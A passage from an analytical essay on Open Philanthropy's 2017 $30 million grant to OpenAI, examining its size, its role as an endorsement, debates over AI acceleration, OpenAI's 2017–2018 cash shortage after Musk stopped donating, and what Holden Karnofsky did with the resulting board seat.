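| General support, 2020 | $7,703,750 |
| AI safety retraining program | $150,000 |

These five grants total $14.8 million, about half of the grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget in 2017, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million a year. For $10 million a year, it could have fully funded four organisations of that size, if it could have found four it wanted to fund.

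Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI that it didn't have about OpenAI. It was unconvinced by MIRI's research approach and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. It increased its grant to MIRI in 2017 mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably, but its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. It also disliked supplying too much of any one organisation's income, and was comfortable with OpenAI because OpenAI had other large donors.

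The grant is still among the largest in the field, even though the field has grown. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving, was operating on a $36 million grant. Before adjusting for inflation, that is only a fifth more than OpenAI received nine years earlier.

The grant looks smaller from OpenAI's side, but still substantial. It was almost a quarter of the nonprofit's donations through 2021, and not far short of Musk's total. The nonprofit's 2016 revenue is a better comparison for 2017, and one annual instalment equalled about three quarters of it.

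### The review

Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI research groups, and how closely the two organisations agreed on the main questions about AI risk. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. It would use the deeper review to decide on renewal, based on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one.

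No such review seems to have been published. By early 2020, when the three years were ending, OpenAI had adopted its capped-profit structure and Microsoft had begun to invest. This made renewal a less pressing question, but whether the partnership had changed anything was still of interest. According to second-hand accounts, Open Philanthropy's staff believe it led to good changes that they can't describe because of confidentiality. This is plausible, since board discussions are usually confidential, but outsiders can't assess it. Only the original question about OpenAI's importance has an answer that anyone can verify, and Open Philanthropy was right about it.

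### The grant as an endorsement

Some people thought the board seat was a bargain, because $30 million was only 3% of OpenAI's billion dollars. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman argued the opposite. He reasoned that an organisation with a billion dollars would not sell a board seat for so little just to raise cash, so it must have wanted something else, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's public approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the approval emphatic.

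Hoffman's argument started from a wrong figure, since the billion dollars was pledged and not in the bank, as a commenter pointed out under the post. An extra $10 million a year was a lot of money to OpenAI in 2017, so it didn't need a hidden motive to accept. Hoffman replied that if the money was significant, then Open Philanthropy was greatly enlarging an organisation whose mission would increase AI risk, which he thought was worse. Given the financial record, this second complaint is the more serious one if one shares his view of OpenAI's mission.

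Commenters offered Hoffman several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a board seat for free, and charged for it only so that it could politely refuse other organisations. The grant might have been a trial, with more money to follow if the partnership went well. Or there may have been a safety project that neither side could talk about. Hoffman objected that several of these theories implied that Open Philanthropy had misled the public about its reasons, and he preferred to take its published explanation at face value.

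The best objection was that OpenAI didn't need anyone's endorsement, because it had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted. Hoffman replied that he worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about those who would start following it a year later. He thought they would see OpenAI on the same list of grants as MIRI, hear no criticism from Open Philanthropy, and conclude that the experts agreed OpenAI was good for safety.

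Open Philanthropy itself believed that its grants signaled endorsement. It had kept MIRI's first grant small partly because a large one "might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". This concern eased in October 2017 only because it had made several other grants in the field. In March of that year, it had given OpenAI sixty times as much as MIRI's first grant without publishing a similar concern. So Hoffman was probably right that the grant worked as an endorsement, even though he was wrong about why OpenAI took it.

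### Staff and acceleration

The critics argue that the grant did harm because safety-minded people took it as an endorsement of OpenAI and went to work there. They think this work did more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

Open Philanthropy hoped that working with a leading laboratory would, among other benefits, give safety research more legitimacy and improve the careers of people who wanted to do it. The grant also reached job-seekers through the 2018 interview, which was for a careers charity whose largest funder was Good Ventures. Its advertised topics included why Open Philanthropy had invested in OpenAI. Nobody has counted the people who joined OpenAI because of the grant, but Amodei and Christiano were there before it, and ambitious researchers had obvious reasons to go there whatever Open Philanthropy thought.

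In 2023, after ChatGPT had made the speed of AI progress a public concern, a defender of the grant argued online against its critics that the $30 million was trivial compared with the labour of all the effective altruists who had worked at OpenAI. The defender guessed that those staff had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, and said that this was higher than other people's guesses. The defender also thought the grant was quite possibly the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because influence over OpenAI was worth so much and had cost so little.

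The estimate is easy to misuse because it is one person's impression, with no calculation behind it, and it covers everyone from the movement who worked at OpenAI. Its author said that most of them would have been there without the grant. The grant's share of the acceleration depends almost entirely on what fraction of them were there because of it, which nobody knows. If the fraction was one in twenty, and the acceleration was proportional to the number of people, the grant's share would be between nine days and about eight weeks. If it was one in five, the share would be between five weeks and seven months.

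In the rest of that argument, a critic suggested that a contribution of even 0.001% to the AI race could outweigh the good the grant did. The defender answered that a 0.001% acceleration would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but thought the real acceleration was much larger. The critic then guessed that a 0.1% acceleration would do more harm than a 5% improvement in focus would do good, but admitted being unsure enough that the reverse could be true. These figures are guesses, but they help show that the two disagreed about how to weigh lost time against influence over OpenAI.

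A critic attacked the grant more harshly in 2024, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The critic argued that OpenAI was plainly putting progress ahead of safety, that this had always been likely because people seldom turn down huge profits, and that everyone involved in recommending the grant should be kept out of AI safety decisions. The critic also claimed that the board's failure to remove Altman proved that buying influence hadn't worked, and that the grant had let OpenAI look safer than it was and had sent people to work there.

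Defenders replied that this judged a bet by its result. For a few days in November 2023, traders on prediction markets thought it plausible that Altman would stay out, and if he had, the same critics might have called the board seat a triumph. Defenders also argued that punishing funders for failed bets would make them timid, since nobody punishes them for ignoring good opportunities. These are fair points against the demand for exclusion, but they don't excuse the omission in 2017, when anyone could have asked whether an unrestricted gift to an AI laboratory would accelerate AI. Acceleration was never the purpose of the grant, as one reply pointed out, but unintended effects still count, and Open Philanthropy had written that it expected the general support to be beneficial too.

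### Karnofsky's later assessment

Karnofsky defended the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023), an interview released on 3 January, a few weeks after ChatGPT and ten months before OpenAI's board crisis. Dwarkesh Patel asked how he thought about gifts that might do harm, and mentioned OpenAI as the example people raised.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky agreed with critics that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it gives the world less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He guessed that it was much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have done similar work in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been good for the world and rejected the claim that it was a negative force.

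He then separated the grant from the company. Much of the purpose, he said, was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so one could think badly of OpenAI and well of the grant. This is the right distinction. His comparison between OpenAI and an imaginary rival is relevant to whether OpenAI should have existed, but the grant did not create OpenAI. The relevant alternative for the grant is an OpenAI with less money and without Karnofsky on the board, and he gave no example in this answer of a decision that would have gone differently. (People sometimes quote his overall ranking of the grant from this interview, but the transcript garbles the sentence, and it could mean either that he thought the grant was one of the better ones or that he didn't.)

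He also said that before making large decisions, Open Philanthropy tried hard to understand the possible harms. It went ahead if the benefits still seemed larger, knowing that some grants would have unintended consequences. He did not claim that it had avoided all harm.

By 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, Karnofsky sounded less sure that anyone could tell whether work on AI did good. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin suggested that some safety projects might now be 60% likely to help and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful. Karnofsky thought that was too optimistic for people trying to affect the long-run future, whose odds he considered barely better than even. He said that even alignment research might give people false confidence or draw effort away from a better approach, and that he had to live with the possibility that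 his own total impact would be negative.

Karnofsky still believed in working from inside. He argued that a competitive AI company can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, put pressure on them to look equally responsible, and show the world how powerful models behave. A company that slowed down alone would achieve little, in his view, because others would welcome having one less competitor. This resembles the 2017 case for OpenAI, except that the influence now comes from a company's market position instead of a foundation's board seat. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of the argument, given his job and his marriage to Daniela Amodei.

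Christiano, the other adviser in the 2017 disclosure, returned to OpenAI in September 2026 as a member of its nonprofit board and of the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. He also took a precaution that Open Philanthropy had not taken in 2017, writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices and that the public should judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can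 verify.

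## OpenAI's cash shortage of 2017 and 2018 and who could have replaced the grant

When Open Philanthropy published its grant in March 2017, Musk was still giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter. His last quarterly gift came in May, according to a deposition that *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* describes. In August Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, told Musk that he had held back the latest payment and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. When the talks collapsed on 20 September, he wrote that he would give nothing more until the others had "made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. He kept paying the office rent until 2020, however.

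OpenAI had planned its budget around Musk. In February 2016 he agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with Altman giving $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. Altman gave much less than that in cash. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found only one gift from him in tax filings, a $3.75 million loan that he later forgave. He testified that he also gave early employees equity worth several times as much, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

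Musk resented how much of OpenAI's funding came from him. Brockman's notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record him complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He conceded that Moskovitz had donated, but added that Moskovitz "doesn't even show up personally". His figure was about right. Birchall had put Musk's giving at $31.4 million for 2016 and 2017, two thirds of the $47 million in contributions on the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Good Ventures' first $10 million was another fifth, which probably made Moskovitz and Tuna the second-largest donors.

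Reid Hoffman stepped in when Musk stopped giving. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that Hoffman covered salaries and operations, but it didn't say how much he gave. TechCrunch found that his foundation, Aphorism, gave $5 million "in 2017 and 2018", but TechCrunch's total for donors other than Musk adds up only if the foundation gave $5 million in each year. Each year's $5 million would equal one of Musk's missed payments, or about four months of OpenAI's 2017 payroll.

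In October 2022, Altman wrote to colleagues that Hoffman had supported OpenAI "in a moment where no one else would" and that the situation had been "pretty existential" (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Altman had a reason to exaggerate Hoffman's help, because he was defending him to Sutskever, who felt betrayed that Hoffman had co-founded a rival laboratory. It is unclear whether Altman meant Hoffman's gift in 2017 or his larger investment in 2018. Still, Altman wrote the message privately, more than a year before Musk sued, and it is the best evidence that other money was hard to find.

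Musk testified that, as far as he knew, the end of his donations had never left OpenAI unable to pay a critical expense (Lawler 2026, *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*). This is compatible with Altman's account, since Hoffman may have paid those expenses.

### The 2018 fundraising drive

In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from donors, while Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions, according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. Musk told him nobody would give that much, but encouraged him to try.

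Altman's estimate was the accurate one. He testified in May 2026 that Musk's decision had left OpenAI "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", and that OpenAI wanted to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. He also said that Musk's departure from the board in February 2018 had made people doubt OpenAI's funding and wonder whether Musk would take revenge. Altman had an interest in making the shortage sound severe, because OpenAI's defence was that donations could never have paid for its work. But his figure matches the tax return, which lists $49.9 million in contributions for 2018.

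That total includes Good Ventures' second $10 million, which Open Philanthropy had promised the year before. So the drive raised less than $40 million beyond what OpenAI already expected.

OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure and several new donors on 20 February, and said Hoffman was "significantly increasing" his contribution. The trial evidence identified other donors, including Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

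| Donor in 2018 | Amount | Link to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve | Reportedly over $20 million | None known |
| Good Ventures | $10 million | Strong |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | About $5 million, besides a $50 million investment | None known |
| Fidelity Charitable, a fund that passes on other people's gifts | Part of $7.8 million given from 2018 to 2020 | Depends on the original donor |
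| Amazon Web Services | Unpublished | None known |
| Alameda Research | Unpublished | Strong |
| Jaan Tallinn | Unpublished | Strong |
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | Unpublished | Not established |
| Michael Seibel of Y Combinator; the athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton | Unpublished | None known |

The Fidelity money may well have been Musk's. One trial exhibit is a June 2017 application to Fidelity for a "Musk Foundation Charitable Fund", and his rent payments of about $175,000 a month would have come to $6.3 million over the same three years. If so, Musk's rent payments made him one of the major donors to a fundraising drive that his own withdrawal had made necessary.

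Tallinn and Alameda matter more here because their donations bring the total from effective-altruist-linked donors to OpenAI above Open Philanthropy's $30 million. Nobody has published how far above, but the tax return sets a limit. Subtracting Good Ventures, Hoffman and $20 million for Newell leaves less than $15 million for everybody else that year. Linked donors therefore supplied at least a fifth and at most half of OpenAI's 2018 contributions. Half would require Tallinn and Alameda to have given nearly all of the remainder, which is unlikely, especially since Tallinn does not appear among the major donors in the trial evidence.

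Open Philanthropy's grant may also have attracted some of these people. Tallinn first appears as a donor eleven months after Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the grant. But there is no direct evidence of this, and the grant seems to have had the opposite effect on Musk, who cited Moskovitz's absence from the office as a sign of how little other donors cared.

### How many months the grant paid for

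Good Ventures paid its three $10 million instalments in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to TechCrunch's account of the filings. OpenAI's finances changed a lot over those years. The table combines the tax returns with TechCrunch's figures for cloud computing (renting computers in another company's data centres).

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Cloud computing | Net assets at year's end |
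|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.3 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.9 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $30.6 million | $2.2 million |

In 2017 OpenAI spent $2.4 million a month, so the grant's first $10 million, which was 30% of that year's revenue, paid for a little over four months of spending. By 2018 OpenAI was spending $4.3 million a month, and the second instalment paid for ten weeks.

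The third instalment came too late to help with the shortage. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019 and moved most of its staff there, and the nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million for the year. The date of this payment is also slightly doubtful. TechCrunch reported a separate $30 million gift in 2019 from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that can hide the original donor's name. With the $10 million from Good Ventures, that makes $40 million, but the nonprofit's contributions for 2019 were only $33.6 million. OpenAI may have recorded one of the gifts in a different year, or TechCrunch may have counted some of the money twice. Either way, only the first $20 million bears on whether OpenAI could have got through 2017 and 2018.

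The year-end figures support Altman's description of the runway. At the end of 2017 OpenAI had net assets of $7.1 million, equal to three months of spending at its 2017 rate or seven weeks at its 2018 rate. Some of those assets were probably computers and other property that OpenAI could not use to pay salaries, so the cash may have run out sooner.

OpenAI ended 2017 with a surplus of $7.1 million, after receiving a first instalment of $10 million from Good Ventures. Without that instalment, and with the same spending, it would have owed $2.9 million more than it owned. By the earlier test, Good Ventures was therefore indispensable that year unless someone else would have supplied at least $2.9 million. Over 2017 and 2018 together, Good Ventures gave $20 million and the surplus was $2.2 million, so someone else would have had to supply at least $17.8 million.

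The founders could have covered the first of these sums, the 2017 gap, themselves, at least as a loan. In September 2017, while they were discussing who would own the proposed for-profit company, Brockman told Musk that he and Altman could each invest much more than Sutskever, and that Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million if he borrowed from them. Hoffman might also have given more than he did.

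Replacing the remaining $15 million in 2018 would have been harder, but OpenAI didn't need to spend all of it to survive. Its spending rose by $22.9 million between 2017 and 2018, and cloud computing accounts for $22.7 million of the increase. Payroll fell from $14.6 million to $13.2 million. If OpenAI had found no replacement and had cut the whole $15 million from its cloud budget, it would have kept its staff and still had about twice as much computing as in 2017, though only about half as much as it used in 2018.

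A cloud company might have supplied some of that at a discount. Microsoft had offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016, and in February 2018 OpenAI moved from Amazon to Google, promising to spend at least $63 million over two years. OpenAI had a few weeks of cash, so this commitment suggests that the founders by then expected more money. Google might have accepted a smaller contract, and Microsoft or Amazon might have bid for the work.

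The grant's most likely direct effect on OpenAI in these years was to let it buy more computing. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that the full version of Dota 2, the video game OpenAI was teaching its software to play, would need experiments at least ten times larger. With half the computing, OpenAI would probably have got its results later.

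### Moskovitz's account

In March 2023, Moskovitz wrote on the EA Forum that there was "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He was replying to someone who had asked what Open Philanthropy had done with its board seat, and he thought the questioner mistakenly believed that the grant had helped create OpenAI. Before answering, he had reread some of the communications from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky.

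He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have had less runway and would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner. Alternatively, the other early funders might have promised more. As he remembered it, Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, and "no worries" if it declined. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI development and was sceptical that it had sped it up.

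A commenter objected that OpenAI had to not only start up but also produce something impressive before its cash ran out, or Microsoft would never have given it a billion dollars. Frontier research is unpredictable, the commenter argued, and if an expensive experiment failed in 2017, a laboratory with more money left could afford to adjust the settings and try again.

To illustrate this, the commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where each draw has a 1% chance of being a winner. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is

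1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>.

OpenAI spent about $91 million from 2016 through 2018. If every million had bought one draw with a 1% chance of success, its overall chance would have been about 60%. Without Good Ventures' $20 million, it would have been 51%. On these invented odds, the grant added nine percentage points, a large effect, whereas Moskovitz thought the decision had almost no effect on whether OpenAI got going. The commenter agreed that the effect would be tiny if OpenAI had access to much more money. With $500 million from elsewhere, another 20 draws would add only about a tenth of a percentage point.

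Moskovitz thought this was a bad comparison. He argued that when the cash ran out, OpenAI only had to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to pay for the work that would impress Microsoft. It did not yet have to be impressive enough to raise $1 billion. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did pure research for most of its life, and had seen it raise many rounds. This took some smaller milestones and an investor who was excited by the story. He also pointed out that OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion, which in theory it could have drawn on.

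### What the trial evidence adds

Critics were blaming Moskovitz for speeding up a dangerous technology, so he had a personal stake in arguing that his money changed little or even slowed things down. Much of what he wrote has still held up well, and later evidence helps show which parts are stronger.

He was right that OpenAI would have started without the grant, since it had started before the grant was made. But this doesn't show whether it would have survived 2018 without the money. Altman's relaxed attitude doesn't show this either, because he was talking to Open Philanthropy while Musk was still paying. In March 2017 Good Ventures' money added to Musk's $20 million a year. By December Musk had skipped two payments worth $10 million, and Good Ventures' first instalment exactly offset them. Neither Moskovitz nor Altman could have known this would happen when they agreed on the grant.

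The billion dollars in pledges is the weakest part of his argument, because the pledges were worth very little in a crisis. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got half. TechCrunch reported that YC Research, one of the donors named in the launch announcement, never gave anything, and it found no record of a gift from Peter Thiel. Musk had once promised to cover whatever the others didn't, but he had stopped paying.

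His main point, that a small bridge was enough, is much stronger. The tax returns imply a bridge even smaller than the $30 million he had in mind. Investors were also interested before OpenAI had spectacular results. In an email of 31 January 2018, which OpenAI published in its 2024 account of the dispute, Brockman told Musk that his fundraising conversations had shown an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments" from the same people. That March, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a limited return, apparently just to get access to OpenAI's work. Interested companies don't always invest, and both reports are somewhat optimistic, because Brockman was trying to persuade Musk to stay involved and Zilis was passing on what Altman had told her.

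Brockman's notes from November 2017 give the commenter some support. He guessed that OpenAI would be in a "totally diff world" for fundraising once its robot hand and its Dota team had succeeded, so at least one founder thought that the money depended on results. Right after estimating that OpenAI would need $150 million for 2018, he also wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". This seems to contradict the urn comparison, but he probably meant dollars beyond the $150 million. OpenAI spent about a third of that estimate, and at that level another $10 million could still have bought useful experiments.

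The urn comparison also leaves out how OpenAI would have responded to running low. A laboratory about to run out of draws can sell shares, cut other spending or choose cheaper experiments. Nine percentage points is therefore too high even on the commenter's own odds, unless OpenAI would have done none of these things. The comparison works better as an argument about timing, because fewer draws in 2018 would have meant a longer wait for a success even if the eventual chance of one hardly changed.

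Moskovitz's preferred alternative, an earlier for-profit company, fits the record well for 2018. The founders had been planning one since the summer of 2017. In April 2018 Altman wanted to close a first investment round within four to six weeks, mostly with Hoffman's money. He was still circulating terms to investors at the end of August, and he announced the new company in March 2019. The grant's first two instalments together paid for about six and a half months. Without them, Altman would have had a strong reason to keep to his original timetable, and the main effect of the missing grant might have been a first round in the spring or summer of 2018.

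The autumn of 2017 is more awkward for him, because an early fundraising round then would have meant dealing with Musk, who was still on the board and in practice had considerable veto power. Brockman wrote that he couldn't see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". Musk wanted majority ownership and control, and after the talks failed he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, where by OpenAI's account it would immediately have had a billion-dollar budget. With $10 million less in the bank, the others would have been negotiating with Musk while nearly broke. Brockman noted that they had a "great position of power" but that it could disappear quickly.

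The founders' independence from Musk is probably the most important thing the grant could have affected. Without it, they would more likely than not have held out, because they strongly preferred remaining a nonprofit to joining Tesla, the gap was only $2.9 million, and they still had alternatives to Musk, including Hoffman and their own savings. But their independence in those months was less secure than OpenAI's survival, and Good Ventures' money made it easier to refuse him.

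### Khosla, Hoffman and Microsoft

The money OpenAI raised next is the best available guide to what could have replaced the grant. In January 2018 OpenAI considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of cryptocurrency tokens, hoping to raise $10 billion. Some of its safety staff worried about the consequences, Musk supported the plan at first but later refused to, and the founders dropped it. Altman then designed the capped-profit company. Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million in 2018, according to TechCrunch, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla invested another $50 million. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that the two men had led the first round.

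Lazarus (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, from an interview with Khosla, that his investment valued OpenAI at $1 billion. At that valuation, OpenAI could have replaced the missing $17.8 million by selling less than 2% of itself. Even at a tenth of the valuation, it would have had to sell only about 18%. Moskovitz meant roughly this when he said that OpenAI could have raised a bridge "at any valuation". At a low valuation the founders would have given up a lot, but much less than if they had given Musk a majority.

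Khosla's description of his OpenAI investment suggests that investors like him were rare. He said it was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and the only one for which he had sent his firm's backers a letter of apology. He told them he knew it looked "foolhardy". He has good reason to enjoy telling this story now that the stake is worth billions, but OpenAI's terms were unattractive by ordinary standards. In a document sent to investors in August 2018, OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that they might never make a profit. Hoffman had been a donor before he was an investor. The people willing to buy shares in OpenAI in 2018 overlapped with the people willing to give it money, so opening the company to investors added fewer new funders at first than one might expect.

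It was enough to end the shortage, though. On 17 December 2018, seven months before Microsoft invested, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Two more years at the 2018 rate would have cost $103 million, and Hoffman and Khosla's investments came to $100 million, so Altman must have been counting on other money as well if he expected to grow quickly.

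Microsoft's $1 billion investment, announced in July 2019, is less useful as evidence about 2017 than its size suggests. It was a hundred times Good Ventures' annual payment, but it came after OpenAI had two more years of results to show, which Good Ventures' money had arguably helped pay for. TechCrunch reported that about half of the investment was credit for Microsoft's cloud service, while Altman said that it was cash, according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019). The difference mattered less to OpenAI than it would have to most companies, because computing was its main expense.

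The Microsoft deal does show that donations were about to become a small part of OpenAI's funding whatever Good Ventures did. Altman testified that the roughly $50 million he and Brockman had raised from donors was far too little when OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer replied that Stanford had raised $3 billion. But Stanford has had more than a century to produce rich alumni, and OpenAI had just failed to raise $100 million. A few more donors like Moskovitz and Tuna could have postponed the search for investors, perhaps by a year or two, but they could not have made it unnecessary.

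Investors also wanted something in return. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion, but the company invested only half because it hoped a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The lawyers were trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its charity, so their account of Microsoft's motives deserves some caution. Microsoft did get a licence to use OpenAI's technology and a possible return of twenty times its money, whereas Good Ventures had asked for neither profits nor products. If investors had replaced Good Ventures' $20 million, OpenAI would probably have had a similar amount to spend, but it would have come under commercial pressure several months earlier.

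## The OpenAI board seat and the dispute over nonprofit form

Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in the spring of 2017, and by July Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were planning a for-profit company. Open Philanthropy had wanted the seat mainly to influence safety, but the first big decision to come up was about OpenAI's legal form.

### What one director can do

The board of an American nonprofit has final authority over it, and a majority of the directors can dismiss the chief executive, elect new directors or approve a new structure. A single director can ask for documents, argue with the others and cast one vote, but normally can't veto a decision or give orders to the staff. Directors owe loyalty to the charity's purpose, not to the donor whose grant came with the seat. Karnofsky could properly argue for what Open Philanthropy wanted only if he thought it was good for OpenAI's mission, though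 he probably saw little difference between the two.

How much Karnofsky's vote mattered depended on who else was on the board. After Musk left in February 2018, the other directors were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, three founders who could outvote him whenever they agreed. OpenAI then added outsiders, and by 2021 only three of its nine directors worked there. Employees no longer had a majority, but Karnofsky's share of the vote had fallen from one in four to one in nine.

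Directors can also act only on what they know. According to Daily Journal, Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, testified in 2026 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not hearing about things. Karnofsky was probably better informed in 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 employees and he planned to visit the office every week.

### What Karnofsky did with the seat

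The fullest description of Karnofsky's work comes from Moskovitz, who talked to him about it before writing on the EA Forum in 2023. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what difference any one board member makes. His description doesn't cover whether OpenAI did anything differently because of Karnofsky's efforts.

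The second-hand reports of good but confidential changes are no more specific. One comes from a commenter in the same discussion, who remembered a remark by an Open Philanthropy researcher.

Karnofsky has not publicly identified any decision that he changed as a director, even in his January 2023 defence of the grant. He has since disclosed that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. Altman later wrote that he thought a few of effective altruism's heroes were really great, and gave Karnofsky as his example. The two men therefore seem to have got on well, which could mean that Karnofsky was persuasive in private or that he gave Altman little trouble.

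One commenter thought a board seat was a lot to give up, and that OpenAI would have given one only if it had no better way to raise money. Moskovitz replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their major funders and lose little by it unless the relationship turns hostile. He had sat on boards himself and was probably right. But if OpenAI lost little by giving up the seat, the founders can't have expected Karnofsky to stop them from doing something they badly wanted to do.

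### The 2017 talks about a for-profit company

The founders wanted a company because they had concluded they needed far more computing power. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the main chips used to train AI models, as soon as possible. He estimated that the hardware would cost up to $12 million and that running it for a year would cost $5 million to $6 million. He also wanted to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. The eventual goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Sutskever thought OpenAI could build it with less than $10 billion of hardware.

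The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed a timetable, which OpenAI published in 2024: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top human players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

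Most of the argument that followed was about control. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders together. He expected the board to grow to about 16 people, which would have cut his share of the votes to a quarter. According to Bloomberg Government, he told the jury in 2026 that he had also meant his majority stake to shrink quickly. But he insisted on "initial control", and on 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI.

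Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give Musk a lot, but in late August they told Shivon Zilis, the go-between, that nobody should end up with absolute control of AGI. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that his terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he was so keen to be chief executive. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes.

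The emails about these terms show no sign that Karnofsky or Open Philanthropy was involved. Brockman and Sutskever still wanted a for-profit company but objected to the power Musk would have over it. OpenAI was still a nonprofit at the end of September 2017 mainly because its founders could not agree on who would control that company.

### Shivon Zilis's email

The best evidence that Karnofsky used his position is an email that Zilis sent to Musk on the evening of 22 September, after talking to Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it in full. Zilis reported that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit, had lost trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. On fundraising, she wrote that "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a more substantial amount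 of money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed to it. "Sam threw out a $100M figure for this if it were to happen," she added.

Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identified "Holden" as Karnofsky, as did The Verge when the email became an exhibit at the trial. No other candidate makes sense. The email suggests Karnofsky knew about the for-profit plan, disliked it, and tried to use the prospect of money to change it. Zilis wrote it privately, years before the lawsuit, and had no obvious reason to flatter or blame him.

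Zilis's account is second-hand, however, because Karnofsky had spoken to Altman, who then spoke to her. She was probably a careful reporter, since keeping Musk informed was much of her value to him. Local News Matters (2026) reports her testimony that, after Musk left the board, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing", and he said yes.

Altman is the less reliable source. Two days earlier, Musk had said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman therefore had good reason to make a nonprofit look affordable and to mention another donor who might fund one. He probably didn't invent Karnofsky's annoyance, but he may have made a vague remark sound like an offer.

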